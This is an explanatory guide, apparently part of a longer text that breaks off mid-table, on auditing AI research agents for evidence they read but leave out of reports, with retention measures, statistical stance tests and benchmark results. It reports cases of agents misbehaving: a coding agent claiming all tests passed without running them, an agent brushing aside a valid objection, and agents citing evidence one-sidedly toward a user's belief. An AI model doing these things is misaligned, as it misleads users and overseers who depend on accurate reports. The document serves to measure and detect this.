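The LMArena figures are for systems from early 2025, and nobody can repeat the test on all of the same models, because OpenAI shut down its GPT-4o search previews in July 2026. Later studies cover newer systems, but most measure something slightly different.

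Singha Roy and colleagues (October 2026) checked how many of the cited pages the system had opened. The unopened pages make up the "cited from an excerpt only" group, plus any citations without trace. They used four sets of research questions, and the ranges below run from the lowest set to the highest.

| System | Cited links that the system opened |
|---|---|
| QUEST | 29–74% |
| Sol 5.6 (OpenAI) | 16–30% |
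| Luna 5.6 (OpenAI) | 9–19% |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 1.1–3.5% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.2–2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research (Google) | No log available |

Most of these systems cite mainly from search results, as the Anthropic-based agent did in the Microsoft and Alphabet runs. On one set of questions, 45 of Luna's 65 reports cited no page that Luna had opened. A source-level comparison would reveal very little about those reports too.

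The percentages are not fully comparable because the logs differ. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so an outsider can't tell how much of a page the model received. Singha Roy and colleagues could count only the pages that the Anthropic models fetched in full. QUEST, an open research agent, has the highest share, but it never receives the raw page. A separate model reads each page and passes on an extract selected for the purpose given in QUEST's request. Gemini Deep Research returns only its report and citations, so the sources it opened can't be compared with those it cited.

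Newer evidence is limited on the opposite question of how much of what an agent opens goes uncited. Based on about 20 requests from each of more than ten free accounts, Konitzny says that Deep Research reads far more pages than it cites, but gives no ratio. Peec sells a product that measures this difference, so it has an interest in the claim.

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examines Asta, a tool that searches academic papers and writes reports on them. The number of relevant papers Asta found in its search stage did not predict the number it cited. In half the queries, it cited more papers than it had found relevant in that stage. The study infers that Asta keeps adding and discarding papers while it writes the report.

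A controlled test can avoid many of these problems. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, ran seven language models on the same 144 cases with the same search and open tools and the same limit on actions. The models searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and a citation counted as valid only if it carried a valid source identifier, so the auditor does not have to match addresses. Over the 1,008 runs, the models made similar numbers of searches but differed substantially in how many pages they retrieved, how often they opened one, and how many valid citations they gave. Gaps in provider logs can't explain these differences, since the tools and logs were the same for all seven models.

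### What a count of sources misses

If the four-day-week report cites a trial only for the number of firms that took part, the trial still counts as "opened and cited". Adding such a citation reduces the uncited share without informing the reader about the trial's main result.

Developers may have a commercial reason to add citations like this. Miroyan and colleagues found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. User preference was associated almost as strongly with citations irrelevant to the claim (coefficient of 0.273) as with those that supported it (0.285). This correlation, from a sample of about 800 conversations, does not show that extra citations caused users to prefer an answer.

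In a real example from Singha Roy and colleagues, Luna was asked which of two approaches to building image models looked more promising. Luna favoured treating an image as a sequence of tokens, like text, over an approach built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. Among its strongest evidence it cited the paper on Emu3, a model of the first type. According to that paper, human judges preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. But a table in the same paper gives Emu3 a lower score than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test of image generation. A source-level comparison would miss the lower score because it would record only that the Emu3 paper was cited. To find such omissions, an auditor has to read the cited sources as well as the uncited ones, which in the four-day-week run means all nineteen documents.

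## Matching the findings read with the findings reported

The auditor next lists the findings in the nineteen documents from the four-day-week run and looks for each one in the report. The result of this content-level comparison depends on what counts as a finding, so the auditor should define that before starting.

### The procedure

1. Collect the text that a model received. Use the portion of each page that the harness passed on, not the whole stored copy. Results that the harness cut off go on a separate list.
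2. Extract the findings. Write each one as a sentence that makes sense on its own, with the measure, the direction, the size and any conditions. "Output fell" is too vague to match against anything, but "total weekly output fell by 5% over six months at 38 firms" is specific enough.
3. Keep the relevant ones. Judge relevance from the question alone, before reading the report. An auditor who reads the report first may come to see whatever it left out as beside the point.
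4. Merge repeats. If a trial's paper and a newspaper article give the same result, that is one finding with two sources. If two trials each found a 5% fall, those are two findings.
5. Look for each finding in the report, and record whether the report states, weakens, contradicts or omits it.

A report states a finding if it gives the substance in any wording. It weakens a finding if it gives part of the substance but leaves out something essential, such as the size of the effect or a condition.

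Suppose that two of the ten cited trials, A and B, found a fall in total output. The report gives Trial A's result, but it cites Trial B only for its sample size. Here are four of the auditor's entries:

| Finding in the text a model received | Sentence in the report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Trial A: total output fell by 3%. | "Trial A recorded a 3% fall in output." | Stated |
| Trial B: total output fell by 5% at 38 firms. | "Trials are getting larger: Trial B covered 38 firms." | Omitted |
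| Trial C: output per hour rose by 6%, but only at firms that also cut meetings. | "Trial C found a 6% rise in hourly output." | Weakened |
| Trial D: total output did not clearly change. | "Trial D confirmed that output rises." | Contradicted |

All four trials still count as "opened and cited". The label "weakened" refers to the finding, not to the report's case for a shorter week, which looks stronger when the condition is dropped from Trial C's result.

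Retention puts a number on the whole comparison. Let F be the set of relevant findings after merging, and S the subset that the report states. Then

retention = |S| / |F|.

If an auditor identifies 25 relevant findings, and the report states 14, weakens 4, contradicts 1 and omits 6, retention is 14/25, or 56%. The other 44% includes the weakened and contradicted findings as well as the 6 (24%) that are missing altogether. Giving half credit for the four weakened findings would raise retention to 64%, so a retention figure means little unless the auditor explains how weakened findings are counted.

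A report can also state a finding but not use it in the conclusion. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) describes a pilot on one task in which a model answered one question that required recalling a fact and another that required a decision based on it. The pilot showed that stating a fact is different from using it, and retention measures only whether the report states the fact.

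### Errors at each step

An extractor can miss a caveat. From "output rose for six months, then fell below its starting level", it might take only "output rose for six months". That claim would pass an accuracy check because the source supports it, but the auditor would never check whether the report mentions the later fall. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) therefore tests whether the source supports each extracted claim, whether the claims cover the checkable content of the source, and whether a claim has lost context that would change a fact-checker's verdict. The source supported 99% of the claims from Claimify, the paper's own extractor. Another method tied with it, but Claimify was the least likely of the methods to lose critical context.

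An extractor can also invent findings, which then look like omissions because the report doesn't contain them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared what coding agents did with what the agents told developers. They used a model to list the steps that agents said they would take, then checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand and found that 33 were not in the text. In 9 of the 50 passages, the model also missed a step that the agent clearly stated. Extracting findings from a scientific paper is a different task, but an auditor should check a sample by hand for both kinds of error.

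The retention score depends heavily on which findings the auditor counts as relevant. If the auditor of the four-day-week run also counts findings about staff morale, F might grow from 25 to 50 while S grows only from 14 to 17, and retention would drop from 56% to 34% without any change in the report. The score also depends on how finely the auditor divides the findings, since a trial's result with its size, duration and subgroup could count as one finding or four. Two retention figures are comparable only if the auditor used the same rules for both.

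An auditor can merge too many findings or too few. If the auditor merges the falls in Trials A and B because they sound alike, a report that mentions only one gets credit for both. If the auditor doesn't merge a trial with three newspaper articles about it, leaving out that trial counts as four omissions.

In the last step, the matcher may accept a vague mention. *DRBench Pro*, the benchmark that ran seven models with the same tools, has a good example in a report on roguelikes, a type of video game. One item on its checklist was that later versions of the game *Hack* replaced text characters with graphical tiles. The report discussed graphical tiles, but in a different game, so the item was not covered. A matcher that looked only for the right words would have accepted it. (A matcher can be too strict as well, and miss "about a twentieth less" as a statement of a 5% fall.)

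Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether an agent's log supported the claims in its final message. The model accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A matcher this lenient would make retention look much better than it is.

### How much seven models kept

*DRBench Pro* includes the most direct measurement of retention, which covers 24 research questions and seven models and uses a checklist instead of the extraction step. *DRBench Pro* builds each checklist by starting from a Wikipedia article, following links outwards for up to three steps, and turning each link into an item that a report could cover, such as the fact that the game *Rogue* inspired *Hack*. The full benchmark has about 306 items per question. The agents saw only the question.

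A model judge checked the material each agent had retrieved against the list, then checked the finished report in the same way. Retention here is the share of items fully covered in the retrieved material that the report also fully covered. Across all seven models, the reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the items that the retrieved material had fully covered.

| Model | One link from the main topic | Two links | Three links | All items |
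|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 88.1% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 35.4% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.8% | 49.6% | 32.8% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.7% | 52.0% | 34.0% | 53.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 84.1% | 49.6% | 30.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.5% | 48.4% | 22.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 66.3% | 28.8% | 16.0% | 36.4% |

Every model kept less the further an item was from the main topic. Much of this is probably sensible selection. For example, one item missing from the roguelike report was about the seed values that programs use to generate large game worlds, which *DRBench Pro* calls an optional extension of the topic.

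The 47.0% also combines weakened, contradicted and omitted items, which all count as lost, like the 44% in the four-day-week example. *DRBench Pro* gives no credit for partial coverage, scores a contradicted item the same as one the report never mentions, and does not separate the three.

It's also unclear how much of the lost material the agents had read. *DRBench Pro* says only that it collected the "retrieved materials". Elsewhere it uses "retrieved pages" for everything the searches returned. By that definition, Qwen3.8 Max averaged 74 retrieved pages and 30 calls to open a page per question across the full benchmark. If "retrieved" has the same meaning in the retention analysis, some of the lost items came from pages that the agent never opened.

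Comparing total scores before and after writing would have hidden most of the loss. The benchmark's breadth score measures how many of a topic's main branches a text covers. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, this score fell only from 49.4 to 44.4, a retention of about 90%, but the model kept only 56.5% of the items. The breadth score can stay high when a report loses many details within a branch, and a report can also gain items that the retrieved material did not fully cover. An auditor therefore has to trace each item from the retrieved material to the report.

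High retention doesn't mean a better report, either, because an agent that reads little and repeats all of it would get perfect retention. GLM 5.2 gathered the most material of the seven, by both breadth and depth, and kept a below-average 52.0% of the items, but its reports still had the second-highest coverage.

Report length explains part of the loss. Across the full benchmark, Qwen3.8 Max wrote about 2,300 words per report and Qwen3.7 Plus about 860. In a separate test, *DRBench Pro* reran all seven models on 24 questions with a target of 1,200 words. This test measured how much of the checklist the reports covered, not how much retrieved material they kept.

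| Model | Words, original | Words, with target | Coverage, original | Coverage, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,900 | 1,350 | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | 35.8% | 33.4% |
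| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | 32.1% | 34.0% |

Qwen3.8 Max lost about six points when its reports shrank by almost half, so length matters. But Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a third more and covered slightly less, and Qwen3.8 Max still beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by more than five points when their reports were nearly the same length. The models repeated their research for this test, so some of these differences may come from what they found rather than what they wrote.

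The checklist's biggest limitation for finding suppressed evidence is that its items, such as "*Rogue* inspired *Hack*", don't count for or against a conclusion. *DRBench Pro* measures how much of a topic the agent keeps, so an agent that dropped items at random could get the same score as one that dropped everything that contradicted its conclusion. Testing whether the loss is one-sided also requires recording whether each finding supports or opposes the conclusion.

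### Finding where the loss happened

The auditor can run the same comparison at every stage that the log records: the page, the text a model received, the notes, the draft and the report. In the four-day-week run, the auditor had 25 relevant findings in the text that models received. Say that the stored pages contain another 5, and that the rest of the log gives these counts:

| Stage | Findings fully present | Lost since the previous stage | Where to look for the cause |
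|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pages | 30 | – | – |
| Text a model received | 25 | 5 | Length limit on each page |
| Subagents' notes | 19 | 6 | Summarising |
| Lead agent's context when it starts to write | 17 | 2 | Shortening of the context |
| First draft | 16 | 1 | Choice of material |
| Final report | 14 | 2 | Cuts and edits |

Retention over the whole run is the product of the retention at each stage after the harness passed on the text:

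19/25 × 17/19 × 16/17 × 14/16 = 14/25 = 56%.

Comparing totals shows where findings were lost only if no finding disappears and then comes back, for example from the writing model's training. The auditor should therefore follow each finding by name. Here the writing model's input contained 17 of the 25 findings and its report stated 14, so 3 of the 11 losses happened during writing and the other 8 happened earlier.

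*DRBench Pro* doesn't make this separation and presents the missing items as a possible sign of what each model prefers to include when it writes. But in its set-up, each call to open a page returns at most 6,000 characters, and the agent has to call again to read further. The researching agents then write short evidence notes, and the model that writes the report receives only the question and those notes. Some of the 47.0% may therefore have been lost before that model began writing the report.

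The instructions given to reading agents can also cause findings to be lost. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which a lead agent tells the readers what kind of information to look for, and the readers can inspect hundreds of documents in parallel. If the lead agent asks for "evidence of productivity gains", a reader that leaves out a fall in output is following its instructions. The auditor should therefore compare the reader's notes with its instructions as well as with the page.

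Compaction, which replaces a nearly full context with a summary, is another innocent reason a finding may go unreported. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), an agent given three rules had lost about one after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested constraints that users had set in real coding tasks, and at most 28.6% survived. When a separate component extracted the constraints and kept them outside the summary, over 90% survived in the paper's controlled scenarios. Both papers tested instructions rather than evidence, so findings from web pages may survive at different rates.

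Contrary findings are probably easy to lose when an agent summarizes its evidence. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first. In the four-day-week run, a trial in which output fell is an exception to what most of the cited trials found. A summary such as "most trials report stable or higher output" is accurate and much shorter, but it leaves out that trial. The omission may not reflect a bias toward either conclusion.

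A later step can't repair this from the summary alone. *KVMem* (2026) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose the contexts of two runs differ only in the size of the fall the trial found, which is 5% in one and 0.5% in the other. If both contexts shrink to the summary "one trial found a fall", the model has the same text in both cases and can't tell which result it read without opening the page again.

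Some systems save the output of each stage as files, which makes the stages easy to compare. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent builds a knowledge base from the web. A second agent, which has no web access and must take all its facts from the knowledge base, writes an outline and then one section per session. An auditor can check a finding against the knowledge base, the outline and each section in turn. If a finding missing from the report is in the knowledge base but fits under none of the outline's headings, the second agent probably dropped it when planning the report.

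In a second pilot, *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* tried to make up for missing drafts by restarting a run from an earlier point and telling the agent to write up what it had. One run had originally produced its first draft at step 17, but when it was restarted from step 4 and the agent was told to deliver a final product, it produced a complete plan of 6,542 characters. A forced draft shows what the agent can put together from the material it has at that point, but the original run may never have contained anything like it. The study therefore dropped the method and leaves the draft stage blank for runs without a saved draft.

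Knowing where a finding disappeared doesn't rule out bias. A length limit cuts text regardless of its content, but a subagent writing a summary chooses what to include and could favour one side, just as the final writer could.

### Relevant evidence that agents did not use

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how research agents summarize the text they retrieve. They tested five commercial agents, whose runs they reconstructed from what the web interfaces displayed, and one open-source agent from Salesforce. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions. They chose 75 because two other agents made many errors on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer.

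Zhan and colleagues sort failures into four types. Grounding failures are claims that the sources don't support. Intent failures are plans that misread or skip part of the question, and propagation failures are later steps that build on earlier errors. Omission falls under the fourth type, "noise-induced" failures, in which the agent retrieves relevant evidence but makes too little use of it. They call all four types hallucinations, though an agent can neglect evidence without writing anything false.

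To measure neglect, they cut the retrieved documents into chunks of 15 sentences, group similar chunks into clusters, and rank the clusters by relevance to the question. A cluster counts as used if any of its chunks supported a claim the agent made. Each ignored cluster gets a penalty:

penalty = (number of chunks × number of lower-ranked clusters the agent used) / rank.

Suppose an agent ignores a cluster of three chunks that ranks second but uses ten clusters that rank below it. The penalty is 3 × 10 / 2 = 15. If the same cluster ranked twentieth and the agent used two clusters below it, the penalty would be 3 × 2 / 20 = 0.3. The final score is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum.

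Scores ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's agent to 0.48 for Grok. These scores are not the share of evidence each agent omitted. Zhan and colleagues think Salesforce's agent may have done well partly because it retrieved less. The formula also penalizes an agent only slightly for ignoring a contrary result that appears in a single chunk, even if that result would overturn the conclusion.

A claim in any intermediate summary is enough for DeepHalluBench to count a cluster as "used". If a subagent notes that output fell in Trial B and the final report leaves this out, the score does not count the finding as neglected. DeepHalluBench can therefore locate evidence that never reached a summary, but it misses anything the agent dropped later.

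The study also found that agents used less of the material they retrieved late in a run, even where its average relevance was higher. They also ignored evidence more often when few passages repeated it. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones, and all six agents showed a difference in the same direction. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts a cluster as used if the agent used any one of its chunks, so a large cluster has more chances to count. If the patterns are real, an agent could easily ignore a contrary trial just because it found the trial late and on a single page.

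### Why a high omission rate can mean little

In the study of coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the final message with the log in 5,115 real sessions. On average, the messages left out 90.6% of the logged actions. This sounds alarming, but the measure almost guarantees it. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, and each claim could match only one action. A message with four claims about 59 actions must leave out at least

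1 − 4/59 ≈ 93%,

even if every claim is accurate and well chosen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say themselves that a message covering every action would be as long as the log.

The omission rate was also a poor indicator of which sessions had gone badly. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for session length and the numbers of actions and claims.

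Actions are a poor denominator because most of them are routine, like opening a file to see what is in it. Counting every sentence on every page a research agent opened would have the same problem. Keeping only relevant findings and merging repeats makes the denominator more meaningful, but a 1,500-word report will still leave out much of what is in nineteen documents.

A total rate also gives a trivial omission the same weight as a serious one. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent claimed in its message that all tests had passed. The log showed that it had searched the test files but never run the tests. Leaving out the searches did no harm, but a developer reading the message needed to know that the tests never ran.

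## Telling selective omission from ordinary selection

Retention measures how much evidence an agent drops, but not whether it drops more from one side than the other. To find that out, an auditor has to sort the evidence by side and compare how much of each side the agent reported.

### Comparing the two sides

The auditor takes the claim from the user's question before reading the report. Here the claim is that a four-day week raises output. Sorting documents by whether they support the report's conclusion would be circular, because almost every report cites mostly sources that support its conclusion.

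Suppose the nineteen documents from the four-day-week run divide like this:

| Stance on the claim | Opened | Cited | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Opposes | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Neutral | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 19 | 10 | 53% |

If each supporting document scores 1, each opposing one −1 and the rest 0, the mean stance score is (9 − 7)/19 ≈ 0.11 for the documents the agent opened and (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60 for those it cited. The agent read almost evenly divided evidence, but the citations in its report lean heavily towards the user's belief.

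An agent that paid no attention to stance might still produce this split by luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability. It sets aside the three neutral documents and assumes that the agent picked its 10 citations at random from the other 16, which it could do in 8,008 ways. In 189 of these it cites 8 supporting and 2 opposing documents, and in 7 it cites all 9 supporting documents and 1 opposing one. A two-sided test adds any split in the other direction that is no more likely than the real one. Here that means the 84 ways of citing 3 supporting documents and all 7 opposing ones. So

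p = (189 + 7 + 84) / 8,008 ≈ 0.035.

The auditor can run the same test on findings by comparing the share of each side's findings that the report keeps, instead of citation rates. This report would look worse on that test. It cites only two opposing documents, Trials A and B, and it cites Trial B only for its sample size, so the reader learns of just one fall in output.

### Why one report is weak evidence

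A p-value of 0.035 is weaker evidence of selective omission than it sounds. If an operator ran this test on 1,000 reports with the same numbers of documents, all written by agents that ignored stance, about 35 would show an imbalance at least this unlikely.

Fisher's test also treats the documents as independent, which they aren't. One subagent may have read four of the five uncited opposing documents and put them all in a single note, which the lead agent lost when the harness shortened its context. The test would count that one accident as four separate decisions to omit opposing evidence.

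Stance labels are another weak point, because changing a single debatable label can make the result unremarkable. Trial D found no clear change in total output, but the auditor may have labelled it as supporting because it emphasises a rise in output per hour. If the auditor moves Trial D to the opposing side, the citation rates become 7 of 8 and 3 of 8, and p rises to 0.12.

Even if every document is labeled correctly, an agent may cite opposing documents less often for reasons other than their position. They may be lower in quality, repeat each other, or have been found later in the run, and Zhan and colleagues found that agents use less of what they retrieve late. A report that cites only two of seven opposing documents can still be fair if those two are the largest trials and the report explains the disagreement. Contradiction transparency would capture this, but a citation rate would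 not.

### Adjusting for relevance, quality and duplication

The simplest adjustment is to remove documents that a careful writer would leave out, using the same rules for both sides. In this example:

- One uncited opposing document is about four-day weeks in schools, so it is not relevant to output at firms.
- One uncited opposing document is a newspaper article about Trial B, and one cited supporting document is a press release about another cited trial.
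- One uncited opposing document is a survey of twelve people at one firm, and one cited supporting document is a survey of the same size.

| Documents remaining | Supporting cited | Opposing cited | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a stance | 8 of 9 (89%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 0.035 |
| After removing the irrelevant one | 8 of 9 (89%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0.089 |
| After removing duplicates as well | 7 of 8 (88%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.22 |
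| After removing weak studies as well | 6 of 7 (86%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0.49 |

The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36, which a statistical test can't distinguish from chance. That doesn't rule out biased reporting, because a test on eleven documents will miss all but the most extreme bias. Two opposing trials passed every filter but don't appear in the report, and the auditor should read both.

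Removing weak studies also hides double standards. The agent cited a twelve-person survey that found a rise in output and left out a twelve-person survey that found a fall, so small size can't explain why it treated them differently. Auditors should therefore look for pairs like this before they remove any studies, since a double standard is more informative than the overall rate.

Whoever rates the quality of the studies should see their methods but not their results, and shouldn't know which ones the report cites. Otherwise the rater may mark down the studies that the agent left out, and adjusting for quality would then make biased omissions look like ordinary selection.

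With many runs, a regression can make all these adjustments at once without discarding documents. If P is the probability that the report cites a document, a suitable model is

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × opposes + c × relevance + d × quality + e × repetition + f × position,

where "opposes" is 1 for an opposing document and 0 for a supporting one, "position" is how late in the run the agent opened it, and each question has its own value of a. A negative b means that the agent cites opposing documents less often than supporting ones that are equally relevant, sound, original and early. In the unadjusted example, the odds of citation are 8 to 1 for supporting documents and 2 to 5 for opposing ones. The ratio is 0.4/8 = 0.05, so b is about −3.

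Repeated runs of one question share most of their documents, so they don't count as separate evidence. Xiao and colleagues therefore resample whole questions in their experiments, keeping all the runs of a question together. They also allow for weights, set in advance, that reduce the influence of repeated sources, so three articles about one trial could together count as much as a single article in the mean stance.

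### What counts as a good reason

Systematic reviewers, who aim to find and assess every study on a question, face the same suspicion and have a convention for answering it. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) contains the usual reporting checklist. Reviewers should state their criteria for including studies and give the number of records at each stage, from the search to the final set. They should also cite studies that appear to meet the criteria but that they excluded, and explain each exclusion.

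The rule asks for much less than an account of everything the reviewers discarded. For a research agent, a page about staff morale would need no explanation, but a trial that measured output would. An auditor could check the five uncited opposing documents like this:

| Uncited document | Possible reason | Does the reason hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Study of four-day school weeks | Not about firms | Yes. |
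| Newspaper article on Trial B | The report already cites Trial B | No. The report omits Trial B's result, so the article isn't redundant. |
| Survey of twelve people | Too small | No. The report cites an equally small survey that found a rise. |
| Trial E, in which output fell | Older than five years | Only if the agent applied the same limit to supporting trials. |
| Trial F, in which output fell | None given | No. This is a near miss that the report should mention. |

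The row for Trial E shows why the agent should write down its criteria before it reads the documents. If the agent first mentions an age limit after reading Trial E, nobody can tell whether the limit was the reason for omitting the trial or an excuse.

PRISMA is a standard for reporting, so a review can follow it and still give bad reasons. An agent's report can have the same problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that ran its own experiments and announced that it had refuted a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had created. In its discussion, the agent raised the right objection, that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier version of the data had produced 100% accuracy. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had considered contrary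 evidence and given a reason for rejecting it would have passed this report.

### A precedent from drug trials

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns antidepressants. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States have to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not a journal publishes them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs and looked for each trial in the journals.

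| What happened to the trial | FDA judged it positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published, in agreement with the FDA | 37 | 3 |
| Published as if it were positive | 0 | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

The FDA's reviews correspond to the agent's trajectory, and the journals to its report. A source-level comparison shows that journals published 37 of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive (97%), but only 14 of the 36 it judged negative or questionable (39%). If publication were unrelated to the result, the chance of a difference this extreme would be about 2 in 100 million by Fisher's test.

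Comparing what the articles said makes the difference much larger. Articles on eleven trials presented a positive result as though it were the main outcome, and most of them omitted the main outcome that the researchers had specified in advance. If only articles that agreed with the FDA are counted, the publication rate is 97% for trials the FDA judged positive and 8% for the others. Someone who read only the journals would have found 48 of 51 trials positive (94%), while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

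The evidence here is much stronger than in the four-day-week run, only partly because of the number of trials. The trials all tested similar drugs for the same condition, and companies had submitted them to the same regulator, so irrelevance explains little of the gap. The FDA had also judged each trial by an outcome chosen beforehand, so nobody had to guess at stance labels afterwards. The comparison showed that the published record was one-sided, but Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or the journals had rejected them. An auditor who finds that a research agent's report is one-sided can expect the same difficulty in identifying the cause.

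### Rewriting the report from everything the agent opened

The stance test reveals an imbalance in the citations but not whether it affected the conclusion. To find that out, the auditor can give all the opened documents to a fresh writer and compare the conclusions:

1. Collect the text that models received from all nineteen documents.
2. Give it to a model, in random order, along with the user's question. Withhold the original agent's notes, drafts and conclusion, and any search tool.
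3. Have the model write ten separate reports.
4. Have the same model write ten more reports from only the ten cited documents.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know which documents each report came from to sort the conclusions.

Suppose that nine of the ten reports based on the cited documents conclude that a four-day week raises output, but only two of the ten based on all nineteen documents do. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is more trustworthy than the 0.035 for the citations because the twenty reports really are independent of each other, given the documents. The auditor could then add the uncited documents to the ten cited ones, one at a time, to see which ones change the conclusion.

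Step 4 is essential. If the auditor only compared the original report with a rewrite from all nineteen documents, a different conclusion might come from the new writer rather than the extra evidence.

The rewriting test can miss selective omission or wrongly indicate it. If the fresh writer is the same model as the original, it may share the original's preference and ignore the same trials, so an auditor should repeat the test with a different model. Nineteen papers of the length that Munin handles would also come to between 285,000 and 665,000 tokens, and a writer with that much text may overlook a contrary trial simply because it is one of many.

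No published study appears to have run this test on the documents a research agent opened. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) uses a similar set-up, giving models a fixed set of papers and a request for a survey article so that differences in searching can't affect the result. In one version, a model summarises each paper beforehand and the writing model produces the survey in one pass. In the other, the writing model picks important papers and takes notes from their full text. But the benchmark supplies the papers, so there is no original report from an agent's run to compare with the new one.

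Some indirect evidence suggests that models answer differently when they receive all the documents at once. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models on small collections of documents about invented people and events. (This Xiao is not the one who led *Search Shapes Conclusions*.) In one experiment, the first page of search results always contained one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer, and only their order varied. Each model could make three calls to search or open documents. Placing the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. (Missing responses made the tenth model's results unreliable.) When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all five relevant documents in full, without a search tool, they detected an order effect in only one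 model, of 7.5 percentage points.

A fresh writer might therefore correct some errors caused by the order of the original agent's search results. But Xiao and Yu caution that the two conditions also differ in how much evidence was available and how much effort it took to open it. Their documents were also short, typically 17 or 18 words. Even with all the evidence, GLM-5 declined to choose in 140 of 200 cases when the wrong document came first and in 127 when the right one did. An auditor who gets a noncommittal rewrite should check whether that writer is noncommittal about everything.

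### Changing what the user believes

Another way to separate bias from good judgement is to keep the documents the same and change the user. The auditor runs the question once for a user who believes that a four-day week raises output and once for a user who believes that it doesn't. Suppose the two reports cite the following:

| User's stated belief | Supporting cited | Opposing cited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
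| It raises output | 8 of 9 (89%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | +60 points |
| It doesn't raise output | 5 of 9 (56%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | −30 points |

The gap changes by about 90 points between the two runs. Differences in relevance, quality and duplication can't explain this, because the documents were the same both times and a trial's quality doesn't depend on who is asking. The auditor therefore doesn't have to rate the studies. A single pair of runs could still differ by chance, so the auditor should repeat each run several times.

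If both reports cite 8 supporting and 2 opposing documents, the user's belief didn't cause the imbalance. The opposing documents may be poor, or the agent may lean towards the claim whatever the user thinks. The paired test can't detect that bias, though the rewriting test might.

To isolate omission, both runs should start from the same opened documents and differ only from the writing stage onwards. If the agent searches again, the user's belief may also affect which pages the agent opens, which is a separate problem.

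The prompts need careful design, and *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a good template. It tests whether models take the user's side in a dispute. It takes 60 disputes, assigns the user to each side in turn, and presents the sides in both orders, which gives 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompts. All other text is identical. Averaging across the prompts then separates how often a model agrees with a given position from how often it agrees with the user.

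A user's belief can also be legitimate evidence, since people sometimes know what they are talking about. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring this kind of deference, therefore adds a version of the prompt in which some unnamed person holds the belief. The measure is the change in log odds, log[P/(1 − P)], which makes the effects add up:

total effect = effect of an unnamed person's belief + extra effect when it is the user's.

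Suppose that in 50% of runs with no stated belief, an agent concludes that output rises. This share increases to 60% when an unnamed person believes it and 75% when the user does. The log odds are 0, 0.41 and 1.10. Hearing that somebody holds the belief therefore accounts for 0.41 of the 1.10 shift, and that person being the user accounts for the other 0.69.

Nobody seems to have published a paired-belief experiment that compares what research agents leave out of full reports drawn from the same documents. The closest is another experiment by Xiao and Yu, which used short answers instead of reports. They asked questions such as who wrote an invented book, and gave the agent a collection in which three documents supported the right author and three supported a wrong one. The documents for the right author were firsthand records from the time, while those for the wrong author were later attributions.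 In some runs, the user said they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Each model answered about 200 questions in each condition.

| Model | Accuracy lost when the user held the wrong belief | Wrong answers after opening contrary evidence, no belief → wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
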